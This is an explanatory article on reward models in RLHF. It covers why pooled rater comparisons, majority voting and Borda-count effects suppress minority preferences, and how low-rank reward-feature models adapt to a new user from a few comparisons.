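# Adapting reward models from a few examples to represent minority preferences

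## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to adapt one?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers use it in place of human judgement when they train language models, because training requires scoring far more responses than people can compare. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

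A typical reward model gives a response the same score no matter who the user is. But people disagree about what makes a response good, so some researchers build reward models whose scores also depend on the user.

### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person preferred. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that people often cannot explain why they like one response better, but they don't need to explain their choice to make a comparison.

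Two OpenAI projects set the pattern for collecting human preferences. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed paid labellers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They released 64,832 such comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking saves effort because one ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Although the contractors had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, two of them agreed only about 73% of the time.

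To get from choices to scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal rewards, the chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to every reward changes none of these probabilities because they depend only on the gap, so a reward of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with other rewards.

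The reward model itself is normally a language model with a new last layer. Where the original layer produced predictions of the next word, the new one outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the model scores the chosen response higher by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the two responses equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the rejected response higher by 1, the loss is 1.31. So a confident mistake raises the loss much more than a confident correct answer lowers it.

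Researchers test the result on comparisons kept out of training. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) defines pairwise accuracy as the share of these comparisons in which the model gives the higher reward to the response the person chose. A model that scored responses at random would be right half the time. In practice, the highest achievable accuracy is below 100%, because people disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues reached 72.4% on choices made by the labellers who supplied their training data, about the same rate at which those labellers agreed with one another.

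Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two responses' scores, so a correct ranking by a narrow margin counts as much as one by a wide margin. Averaging accuracy over users can also hide a person whom the model serves badly. If nine users have an accuracy of 75% and a tenth has 40%, the average is still 71.5%.

### How the score changes what a language model writes

In reinforcement learning, the language model generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Both OpenAI teams subtracted a penalty from the score. In the version of Stiennon and colleagues, the language model is trained to maximise

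R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability of response y under the model in training, π₀(y | x) is its probability under the model at the start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the model drifts towards responses that it would once have found improbable. There is a good reason for this: the reward model has only seen certain kinds of text, and far away from them its scores may no longer track what people like.

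A simpler method, best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged. The model generates n responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest reward. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, used the same reward model to improve a chat model with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n is convenient for personalisation because one language model can serve everybody, and only the choice among its responses depends on the user. A reward model can also be used during generation, to raise or lower the probabilities of individual words. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that this often adds a lot of computation.

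Reward models of this type are no longer the only source of rewards. For mathematics and code, developers can often check the answer directly. For open-ended tasks, some now use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model applies to each response, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. *CDRRM* (2026) reports a wider shift towards reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. But Lambert still treats the Bradley–Terry reward model as the standard one for learning from preferences, and most research on adapting to individuals starts from it.

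### Fixed and adaptive reward models

A fixed reward model scores a response y to a prompt x as r(x, y), while an adaptive one computes r(x, y, u), where u represents the user. Suppose a question has a short answer and a detailed one. A fixed model might score them 1.2 and 2.0 for everyone, which implies a 69% probability that any given person prefers the detailed answer. An adaptive model can keep that order for most users and reverse it for someone who has repeatedly chosen shorter responses. The u can also represent a group, which Xie and colleagues consider practical because one person's feedback is often too sparse to learn much from, but a model can learn from the combined feedback of people with similar preferences.

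The most obvious approach would be to train a separate reward model for each user, but Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) argue in *PersonalLLM* that it isn't practical to gather enough data from every user or to store a separate model for each.

Adaptive reward models usually split their parameters into a large set that all users share and a small set for each user. In one version that Barreto and colleagues tested, the shared part is a language model of about two billion parameters and the user's part is a list of 32 numbers. Those numbers are the weights given to reward features, which are properties of a response that the model has learned from many people's choices.

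The split leads to two stages:

- Training uses plentiful comparisons from many people, the training raters. The only extra requirement, compared with a fixed model, is that each comparison carries an ID for its rater, which need not reveal who the person is. The procedure fits the shared parameters and the training raters' own parameters together.
- Adaptation starts when a new user arrives. This person makes a few comparisons, the adaptation examples. The shared parameters stay frozen and the procedure fits only the new user's small set.

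With 32 numbers to fit instead of two billion, a few dozen comparisons may be enough, and the computation is light. (Some methods don't fit any user parameters at this point and feed the new user's comparisons into the model as an input instead, but the division between learning from many people and then adjusting to one is the same.)

When a model predicts new choices by known raters, the prompts and responses are new but the model already has parameters for each person. Barreto and colleagues call this intra-user generalisation. Inter-user generalisation is harder because the model also has to work for people who were absent from training, and it has no information about them until they supply adaptation examples. Even a fixed model loses some accuracy on new people. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four-fifths of their labellers and tested them on the rest,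 accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training set.

A method can work for the raters in its training data but fail to personalise for new ones. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a personalised language model with a learned set of numbers for each person in its training data. Anyone else gets a generic set, which reflects what the training users had in common. Good results for known raters are therefore weak evidence about new users, and experiments on adaptation need to separate the two groups. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) does this by dividing users into two equal groups, training on one and adapting to the other.

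### Real raters and simulated ones

Five datasets come up again and again in this research, and only two of them record the choices of real people.

PRISM is the more diverse of the two. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. These people held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the responses on a sliding scale. Researchers can convert these ratings into comparisons. The dataset's weakness for this purpose is that each person contributed little data. *One Adapts to Any* kept 1,287 of the participants, who had an average of six conversations each.

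Reddit TL;DR is the dataset of summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. It has few raters but many comparisons from each, about 3,750 per person for the 40 whom *One Adapts to Any* retained. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers to agree with the researchers and gave them regular feedback on their performance, so the dataset probably contains less disagreement than it otherwise would.

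The other three use simulated raters:

- UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. GPT-4 scored every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It has no individual users, so researchers invent them, for example by assuming that one user cares only about honesty and another only about helpfulness. Barreto and colleagues instead defined 13 measurable properties, such as length or the number of adverbs, and let each simulated user like or dislike each of them, which allows 8,192 different users.
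- PersonalLLM has 10,402 prompts with eight responses each. Its users are weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that these mixtures closely resemble human behaviour and offer them as a testing ground for methods.
- P-SOUPS comes from Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*. It sets up opposite preferences on three dimensions (expertise, informativeness and style), which combine into eight user types, and GPT-4 makes the choices. On style, for instance, one side wants a witty friend and the other wants an unfriendly answer.

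Simulation lets researchers vary the number of users and how much they disagree, which would be very expensive with real people. But it also makes the problem look simpler than it is. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) notes that synthetic users are perfectly consistent by construction, unlike real people.

### Three senses of "minority"

In everyday use, a minority is a small demographic group, such as a religious or ethnic one. PRISM is the only one of the five datasets built to study such groups, since it links every rating to a profile of the rater's age, ethnicity, religion and country. But PRISM's participants are disproportionately White, Western and educated. Simulated users made from formulas have no demographics.

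"Minority" can also mean the losing side on a single question. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. A system that always gives the more popular response disappoints the 49% every time that question comes up. The people in this kind of minority change from question to question, and nearly everyone is in it sometimes.

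Most experiments on minorities instead study people who often disagree with the majority vote across many questions. Dong and colleagues count anyone whose choices match the majority vote less than 50% of the time as a minority user. From here on, "minority user" has this meaning unless stated otherwise. Minority users need not belong to a small demographic group, and members of such a group may well vote with the majority on most questions, so findings about one group don't automatically apply to the other.

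When Dong and colleagues apply this definition to the datasets, they find minority users only in PersonalLLM. The five busiest Reddit TL;DR raters each match the majority between 81% and 87% of the time, so none of them is a minority user. Oddly, P-SOUPS has no minority users either, even though at least one user dissents on every comparison. Its users' opposite preferences roughly cancel out, so each user matches the majority between 51% and 59% of the time. In PersonalLLM, one of the eight simulated users they selected matches the majority only 33% of the time. A fixed reward model that reproduced the majority vote perfectly would therefore have a pairwise accuracy of 33% for that user, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

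## Why do minority views fade from pooled rater data?

A minority view can be missing from a reward model either because developers never asked the people who hold it, or because they asked and then lost those answers by averaging them with everyone else's.

Suppose that 70% of a population prefers response A and the other 30% prefers response B. People are not perfectly consistent, so suppose also that each group chooses its preferred response 90% of the time. If the raters mirror the population, they choose A in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of comparisons. If only 10% of the raters come from the smaller group, the figure rises to 82%. Recruiting raters in proportion to the population would bring it back down to 66%, but a fixed reward model would still score A higher for everyone, including the people who nearly always choose B.

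### Who does the rating

Ouyang and colleagues sent a voluntary survey to the contractors who rated responses for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and 19 replied. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 89% had at least an undergraduate degree.

OpenAI had also selected these contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the company used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on both tasks. Hiring therefore removed some disagreement before the training data existed. The researchers then wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had joined through a waitlist that began with its employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors don't represent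 everyone who will use or be affected by such models. One remedy they suggested was to train models that can take on the preferences of particular groups, which is close to what adaptive reward models attempt.

Other pools had different biases. Stiennon and colleagues report that the labellers in the earlier summarisation project were more likely to be White and American. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviews 50 papers that used human feedback to steer large language models. Most of the projects employed fewer than 100 people, and sometimes a handful of them supplied much of the feedback. In one Anthropic dataset, 20 people supplied 80% of it, and in OpenAI's WebGPT project five people supplied half. The review describes the raters as overwhelmingly US-based, English-speaking crowdworkers aged 25 to 34 with master's degrees, although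 the InstructGPT survey doesn't fit that description. Only nine of the 50 papers documented their raters well, so outsiders can't easily tell whose views are missing from the rest.

Small rater pools can also miss small groups by chance. If 5% of a population held some view, a developer who drew 40 raters at random would have a 13% chance of drawing nobody who held it. If 2% held it, the chance would be 45%. *Representative Social Choice* (2024), a paper from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), treats this as a statistical learning problem, in which a finite sample of people and issues has to represent the whole population. But real rater pools aren't random samples, and although hiring more people from the same platform makes it less likely that a group is missed by chance, it doesn't remove the platform's own bias.

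Kirk and colleagues tried to recruit more carefully for PRISM. They used the crowdwork platform Prolific and sought UK and US samples that matched each country's census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate country studies so that countries with many active crowdworkers wouldn't dominate the sample. All participants still had to speak English and do paid work online.

The same researchers tested how much the choice of raters matters. They had groups of 10 to 100 participants pick the language model that they rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the wider population liked less. When 100 White Americans picked the model, average satisfaction across the whole US sample was higher than when 100 representative Americans did, but non-White participants were worse off. A developer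 who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-White pool. No pool could have pleased everyone, because even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice among the few responses on the screen.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found that feedback training was associated with a shift in language models' answers towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. They compared nine models with 60 US demographic groups on 1,498 opinion-poll questions, scoring the match between a model's answers and a group's from 0 to 1. OpenAI's davinci, which had no feedback training, matched conservatives and liberals about equally (0.773 and 0.774). Text-davinci-003, which had feedback training, matched both groups less well, and its score fell further for conservatives (to 0.683)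 than for liberals (to 0.721).

All nine models represented people over 65 poorly. A lack of older raters may be part of the reason, since the InstructGPT survey found no raters of that age, but it can't be the whole explanation because some of the nine models had no feedback training. The models are also several generations old.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) used seven open reward models to score possible answers to poll questions, then converted the scores into probabilities. The models varied widely in how closely they matched people overall, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best-matched people were Southerners with less formal education, which is hard to reconcile with the tilt toward educated and wealthy people that Santurkar and colleagues found. The two studies examined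 different kinds of model, and neither traced the bias to particular raters. They support the claim that reward models fit some groups better than others, but a description of the rater pool isn't enough to predict which ones.

Rater demographics don't always matter much. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people judged which of two actions was preferable in everyday scenarios, with ten people per scenario. They favoured actions showing a given trait at about the same rate across the recorded demographic groups. Most of them lived in the US or the UK, so the result is weak evidence about other countries. It also compares only group averages, which can match even when people within each group disagree strongly. In that case, even a demographically balanced pool wouldn't help the dissenters.

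Correcting an unbalanced pool requires knowing who is in it. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses PRISM to test whether training on a more representative panel changes a model's behaviour, and notes that public preference datasets rarely contain demographics as detailed as PRISM's. In the example above, a developer who knew that the smaller group made up 10% of raters instead of 30% could give each of its members more weight, which would restore the 66%, but A would still win.

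*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that whether a rater pool should be representative depends on the raters' role. If their role is to extend the designers' own judgement, it makes sense to hire people who agree with the designers, as OpenAI did. If it is to provide evidence about a community's views, or to exercise authority on the community's behalf as a legislature does, the raters should resemble the community.

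### What the raters get to choose from

Even a representative pool of raters can only express preferences about the responses they see. Suppose a grieving rater would like a religious answer, but every response shown is secular. Their choice will record a preference about length or tone, and their preference for a religious answer will go unrecorded.

Minority views often fade, according to Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries, and asked them to choose among responses that expressed different values. The values varied along two dimensions, one from traditional to secular and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same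 prompts to 21 language models, and in English nearly all the responses were on the secular and self-expressive side. They matched only 41% of the human preferences.

Dataset builders usually collect candidate responses by sampling repeatedly from models like these. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses that way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average. When they instead asked one model to write four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

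They also tested whether the missing variety affects what a model can learn. They took PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o label the responses according to a single value, such as traditionalism, to rule out human disagreement. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses barely moved towards the chosen value, with win rates against the untuned model close to chance. With the deliberately varied responses, win rates rose to roughly 70–90%, so PRISM's diverse participants couldn't make up for its rather uniform responses. GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but it did so in both conditions.

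Zhang and colleagues used the varied responses to build a new dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. The typical participant made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreement directly instead of inferring it from different people's answers to different questions.

### How averaging hides a split

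Now assume that recruitment has gone perfectly and that the raters mirror the 70/30 population. A fixed reward model gives A and B one score each, and training looks for the gap g between them that minimises the average loss:

loss(g) = −0.66 log σ(g) − 0.34 log(1 − σ(g))

The minimum is where σ(g) = 0.66, so g = log(0.66 / 0.34), or about 0.66. (The probability and the gap are nearly equal by coincidence.) If the developer fitted the two groups separately, the gaps would be +2.2 and −2.2. The pooled model therefore understates how much the larger group likes A and gets the smaller group's preference backwards.

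Barreto and colleagues write the assumption behind this as an equation:

P(A preferred to B) = average over users of P(A preferred to B | user)

The average discards how much users differ. A population in which every person chose A 66% of the time would produce the same gap. Without rater IDs, the labels for this pair look the same in both cases, however many the developer collects. Most InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, because extra labels cost money, so there was usually no direct record of disagreement about a particular pair.

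Barreto and colleagues describe the cost of ignoring the user as a game. In one version, the player picks a response and only then finds out who will receive it. In the other, the player sees the user first. If p is a user's probability of preferring A, the best average results in the two versions are related by

average of max(p, 1 − p) ≥ max(average p, 1 − average p)

The left side applies when the system chooses after the user is known, and the right side applies when it chooses once for everyone. If all users lean the same way, the two sides are equal and personalisation gains nothing. In the 70/30 population, the left side is 90% and the right side is 66%. The table also includes a compromise in which the system randomly picks A 66% of the time.

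| Strategy | Larger group's choices satisfied | Smaller group's choices satisfied | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always give A | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| Give A 66% of the time, at random | 63% | 37% | 55% |
| Choose after the user is known | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Randomising helps the smaller group but hurts the larger one so much that the overall figure falls. Choosing after the user is known helps the smaller group without hurting the larger one, so the whole gain of 24 percentage points goes to the smaller group. The remaining 10% is each person's own inconsistency.

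Training a language model on the pooled scores can make the imbalance more extreme. Best-of-n picks the higher-scoring response, so it would choose A over B every time. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model is less extreme in principle. If A and B start out equally likely, the language model that maximises the penalised reward gives A odds of e^(g/β) to 1, where g is the gap between their scores and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, it would produce A 66% of the time, as often as the population chooses it. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02, and with a gap of 0.66 the odds would then exceed 100 trillion to one. Real training stops far short of that optimum, but it pushes in that direction. This may help to explain why text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99% in tests by Santurkar and colleagues, though they didn't test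 this mechanism.

### What a majority vote adds

When several people label the same comparison, a developer can keep all their labels or only the majority's choice. Dong and colleagues write that developers usually merge the rankings before training, by voting or some other method.

Majority voting shrinks the minority's share further. Suppose three raters drawn at random from the 70/30 population judge A and B. A wins if at least two of them choose it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.66² × 0.34 + 0.66³, or 73%. B's share of the labels falls from 34% to 27%, and the fitted gap grows from 0.66 to 1.00. With nine raters A gets 84% of the labels, and with a very large panel it gets nearly all of them. Adding raters to each comparison would help if there were a correct answer that the dissenters had missed, but when people want different things, it removes more of the minority's views from the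 labels.

A lot of real data is susceptible to this effect. Dong and colleagues looked at the five most active raters in Reddit TL;DR. Although the raters' training had encouraged agreement, they disagreed on 49% of comparisons. On 27% of comparisons, at least 30% of the raters disagreed with the majority.

The label also doesn't show how close the vote was, so a response that wins 51 to 49 gets the same label as one that wins 100 to 0. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites evidence that language models trained on such labels get the same reward for a decisive choice whether or not people mostly agreed.

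Responses with majority support can disappear too. In *Hidden Consensus*, a 2026 study of 321 preference judgements, participants could select more than one response, and doing so was the most common choice. A vote that keeps only the winner discards the runner-up even when most people also found it acceptable. One response in the study lost four-fifths of its acceptances this way. So some apparent conflict between raters comes from asking them for a single favourite.

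Testing against majority labels can hide the loss of minority views. In the example, a model that always prefers A agrees with 66% of individual choices, but with 73% of three-person votes and 84% of nine-person votes. Its measured accuracy rises although it serves nobody better. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Gordon and colleagues, which found that standard metrics overstated models' performance on subjective tasks because the metrics used merged labels instead of individual ones. Measures of agreement between raters have a related flaw. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out that a project can raise its agreement score by removing raters who dissent, and then present the result as better data.

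### More than two responses: the Borda count

With only two responses, a fixed model follows the more frequent choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens with more than two. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the criterion the rater had in mind.

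They proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. For a set of N responses, the Borda count of response a is

BC(a) = (1/N) × the sum, over every response b, of P(a preferred to b)

and the fitted model scores a above b exactly when BC(a) > BC(b). The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give each response any score, and pairs drawn uniformly at random from all the responses.

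A reward model that ranks responses by their average win rate can differ from majority rule. Suppose that 60% of people rank three responses X, Y, Z, from best to worst, 40% rank them Y, Z, X, and everyone chooses according to their ranking. X beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. Y beats X only 40% of the time but always beats Z, so its average is 70%. Z's average is 20%. The fitted model puts Y first, although 60% of people prefer X to Y.

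The minority gets its favourite here, so pooling doesn't always work against minorities. But this result depends on including Z, which nobody ranks first. Without Z, X wins. Adding a response that hardly anyone wants can therefore reverse the order of two others, which is one reason the choice of candidate responses matters so much. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may also have a reason to be dishonest. If the 60% pretended to like Y least, Y's average would fall to 40% and X would win.

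The Borda count can undervalue responses that divide people. In a simulation by the same researchers, each option had a number between 0 and 1, and people normally valued it at that number. But for options of 0.8 and above, half the population valued them at twice their number and the other half at zero. These options still had the highest average value, but their Borda counts were only middling, and the scores the model learned closely followed the Borda counts.

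### Strong preferences count for little

A comparison records which response someone prefers, but not how strongly. Suppose 60% of people mildly prefer A, valuing it at 1 and B at 0. The other 40% strongly prefer B, valuing it at 10 and A at 0. Averaged over everyone, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 4. But if people pick their favourite, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose less reliably when they care less. Someone with a gap of 1 picks their favourite 73% of the time, and someone with a gap of 10 does so almost always. A's share is now 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.00005, or 44%, so B wins. Intensity affected the outcome only because the people with mild preferences made more "mistakes".

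The pooled rate is an unreliable measure of how much people care. If A were worth 2 to the 60% instead of 1, they would choose it 88% of the time and A would win again with 53%, although B would still have the higher average value (4 against 1.2). Beyond a certain point, a stronger preference also hardly changes the pooled rate. If B were worth 100 to the 40% instead of 10, the rate would stay at 44%, because they were already choosing B almost every time.

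Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of how this could do harm. A company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college, and most of its customers have high incomes. These customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. Most users gain slightly, but some low-income students never find out how they could afford college.

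The researchers also proved that the fitted ranking does match the ranking by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, under mild conditions on that distribution. Pell Grants don't meet this condition, because opinions on them vary far more than opinions on most advice. In general, no method can recover average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because people who always choose the response they prefer give the same answers whether it is worth 1 or 10 to them.

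Ratings on a scale can capture some of the strength of people's preferences. Kirk and colleagues gave PRISM's participants a slider partly for that reason, but warned that one person's 80 may not mean the same as another's. Researchers who convert the ratings into comparisons discard that information. But giving more weight to strong preferences risks letting the people with the most extreme views dominate the results.

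Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the response. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some labels reflected helpfulness and others harmlessness. The responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed. The method thus detected the conflict without data on which goal each label reflected. It doesn't need rater IDs, but without them it can't identify which users want which response.

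### Is disagreement just error?

All of this assumes that the 30% really prefer B. Perhaps they were tired, misread the prompt, or had no opinion and just picked an answer. If so, averaging is the right response, and an adaptive model would learn their mistakes.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make a serious case for this worry in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They cite sixty years of behavioural research showing that people answer questions on which they have no real opinion, invent preferences on the spot and interpret the same question differently. They argue that these problems are common for the value judgements that matter most in alignment. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency was biased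 in one direction, so collecting more of the same labels wouldn't cancel it out.

That is strong evidence that some labels are unreliable, but it doesn't show that dissenters are the unreliable raters. One person can consistently disagree with the majority, and another can agree with it by clicking at random on easy questions. If unreliable raters can change the majority's verdict, it isn't a safe standard for deciding who is wrong.

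A better test is whether a person's past disagreement predicts their future choices. Suppose a rater has chosen B in two comparisons. If everyone chose A 66% of the time and B only through noise, the chance of a third B would still be 34%. If the comparisons instead divide the population into the same 70/30 groups each time, the rater has a 97% probability of belonging to the smaller group, and the chance of a third B is 88%. Both cases produce the same pooled rates, so telling them apart requires records that link choices to people.

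Researchers have run versions of this test on tasks such as detecting hate speech. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) trained models to predict each rater's labels instead of the majority's, and these models matched or beat the standard approach on seven subjective tasks. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) grouped raters by how often they agreed with one another and modelled each group. This worked better than training on majority labels, which would be surprising if disagreement were only random error. It also worked better than modelling each rater separately, plausibly because one person's labels are sparse and noisy, while a group's labels show what its members have in common.

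Raters who disagree with the majority sometimes know more than it does, and in those cases their disagreement is neither error nor a matter of taste. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig et al., 2023) considers statements aimed at a demographic group that makes up a small part of the rater pool. The majority may be systematically wrong about whether such a statement is offensive, and the researchers could recover useful information by modelling how members of the targeted group would rate it.

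Hate-speech labels differ from choices between chatbot responses, so these results don't settle how much of the disagreement in preference data is real. PRISM offers some more direct evidence. Kirk and colleagues searched it for groups of nearly identical prompts from different people. One group asked whether God exists, and included seven religious and seven non-religious participants. People's preferences still differed within such groups, so differences in what they choose to ask about can't explain all the disagreement. But participants seldom repeated a comparison, so it's hard to say how much of the remaining disagreement comes from individuals choosing inconsistently. Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9 on the scale psychologists use for surveys, where 1 is perfect.

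### Which cause can adaptation address?

Adaptation addresses the averaging by letting the model rank A and B differently for different users once it has evidence about them. The smaller group can then get B without taking A away from the larger one. Developers also don't have to weigh one person's strong preference against another's mild one, as long as each person can receive a different response. When everyone must get the same response, developers still have to decide how much weight to give each person's interests. One option is max-min training, which optimizes for the worst-off group.

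Adaptation is much less certain to make up for poor recruitment. New users express their preferences through their own comparisons, but the reward features are learned from the training raters. If none of those raters cared about some property of a response, the model may have no feature for it that a new user could weight. Experiments are needed to show how well adaptation can still serve such users. It can't help when the language model never writes the response they would have preferred, because a reward model can only score the responses it is given.

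## How can a reward model be fitted to a new person from a few comparisons?

Three research groups proposed nearly the same method in 2025. In each version, a user's reward is a weighted sum of shared reward features, so fitting the model to a new person means finding a short list of weights. Barreto and colleagues call their version the reward-feature model. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, call theirs low-rank reward modeling. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call theirs PReF. Two methods from 2026 keep the weighted sum but find the weights differently.

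### A weighted sum of shared features

With K features, the reward of response y to prompt x for user u is

r(x, y, u) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x, y)

All users share the same features φ, but each user has their own weights w. If a model had only two features, brevity and formality, weights of (1, −1) would describe someone who likes short, casual answers, and (−1, 1) someone who likes long, formal ones. Real features are learned in training and don't have names. Each one is the output of a neural network, so it can track complicated properties of the text, such as how well a response suits the prompt.

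If Δ is the list of differences φ(x, A) − φ(x, B), the Bradley–Terry model becomes

P(u prefers A to B) = σ(w · Δ)

where w · Δ means multiplying each weight by the matching difference and adding up the results.

Bose and colleagues trace the idea to collaborative ranking, a technique from recommender systems. A film recommender, for example, can use a table with a row for each user, a column for each film, and a number in each cell for how much that user likes that film. Most cells are empty because nobody has seen every film. But if everyone's taste is a mixture of a few common patterns, the full table contains much less information than its size suggests, and a few choices from a new user are enough to estimate the rest of their row. Mathematicians call such a table low-rank, which is where LoRe gets its name. With language models, the table would need a column for every possible prompt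 and response, which is too many to store. The reward features solve this problem because a neural network can compute them for any response, including one that nobody has rated.

The method therefore assumes that people's preferences differ along a fairly small number of dimensions. Shenfeld and colleagues found that using more than six features helped little on prompts from PRISM, but the users in that experiment were language models role-playing PRISM's participants. *One Adapts to Any* used the real raters from PRISM and Reddit TL;DR and needed only two features. That isn't strong evidence that people differ in only two ways, because a handful of comparisons per person may be too few to estimate more weights, even if more are needed to describe the person well.

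### Learning the features and the raters' weights together

For a comparison made by rater h, the training loss is

loss = −log σ(w_h · [φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)])

The only change from a fixed reward model is that the rater's ID determines which weights to use. Gradient descent adjusts the features and all the raters' weights together.

In the 70/30 population from the previous section, a fixed model had to use the same gap between A and B for everyone. An adaptive model can fit both groups with a single feature on which A exceeds B by 2.2. Raters in the larger group get a weight of 1 and those in the smaller group get −1, which gives each group its correct gap. The model doesn't need labels for what the feature means or which group a rater belongs to.

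Barreto and colleagues tested whether learning the features from data with rater IDs matters. They trained a fixed reward model on pooled comparisons, froze everything except its last layer, and fitted a separate last layer for each new simulated user. With 10 adaptation examples, this method predicted 62.9% of the users' choices, about the same as the fixed model, while the reward-feature model predicted 70.5%. They concluded that features learned without distinguishing between raters don't capture how people differ. This is plausible, because a property that half the raters like and half dislike doesn't help a fixed model predict pooled comparisons. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the features, because the separate last layers had 1,024 weights per user and the reward-feature model had only 32, which made the last layers harder to fit from 10 examples.

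Joint training is harder than training a fixed model because the loss depends on weights multiplied by features, and both can change. Suppose there is one rater, one feature and one comparison. A weight of 2 and a feature difference of 2 give a gap of 4 and a loss of 0.02, and so do a weight of −2 and a difference of −2. Halfway between these two solutions, both numbers are zero and the loss is 0.69. Training that started there would never leave, because changing either number alone has no effect while the other is zero. With many raters and features, there are many such points where training can get stuck, and the result can depend on the random starting values.

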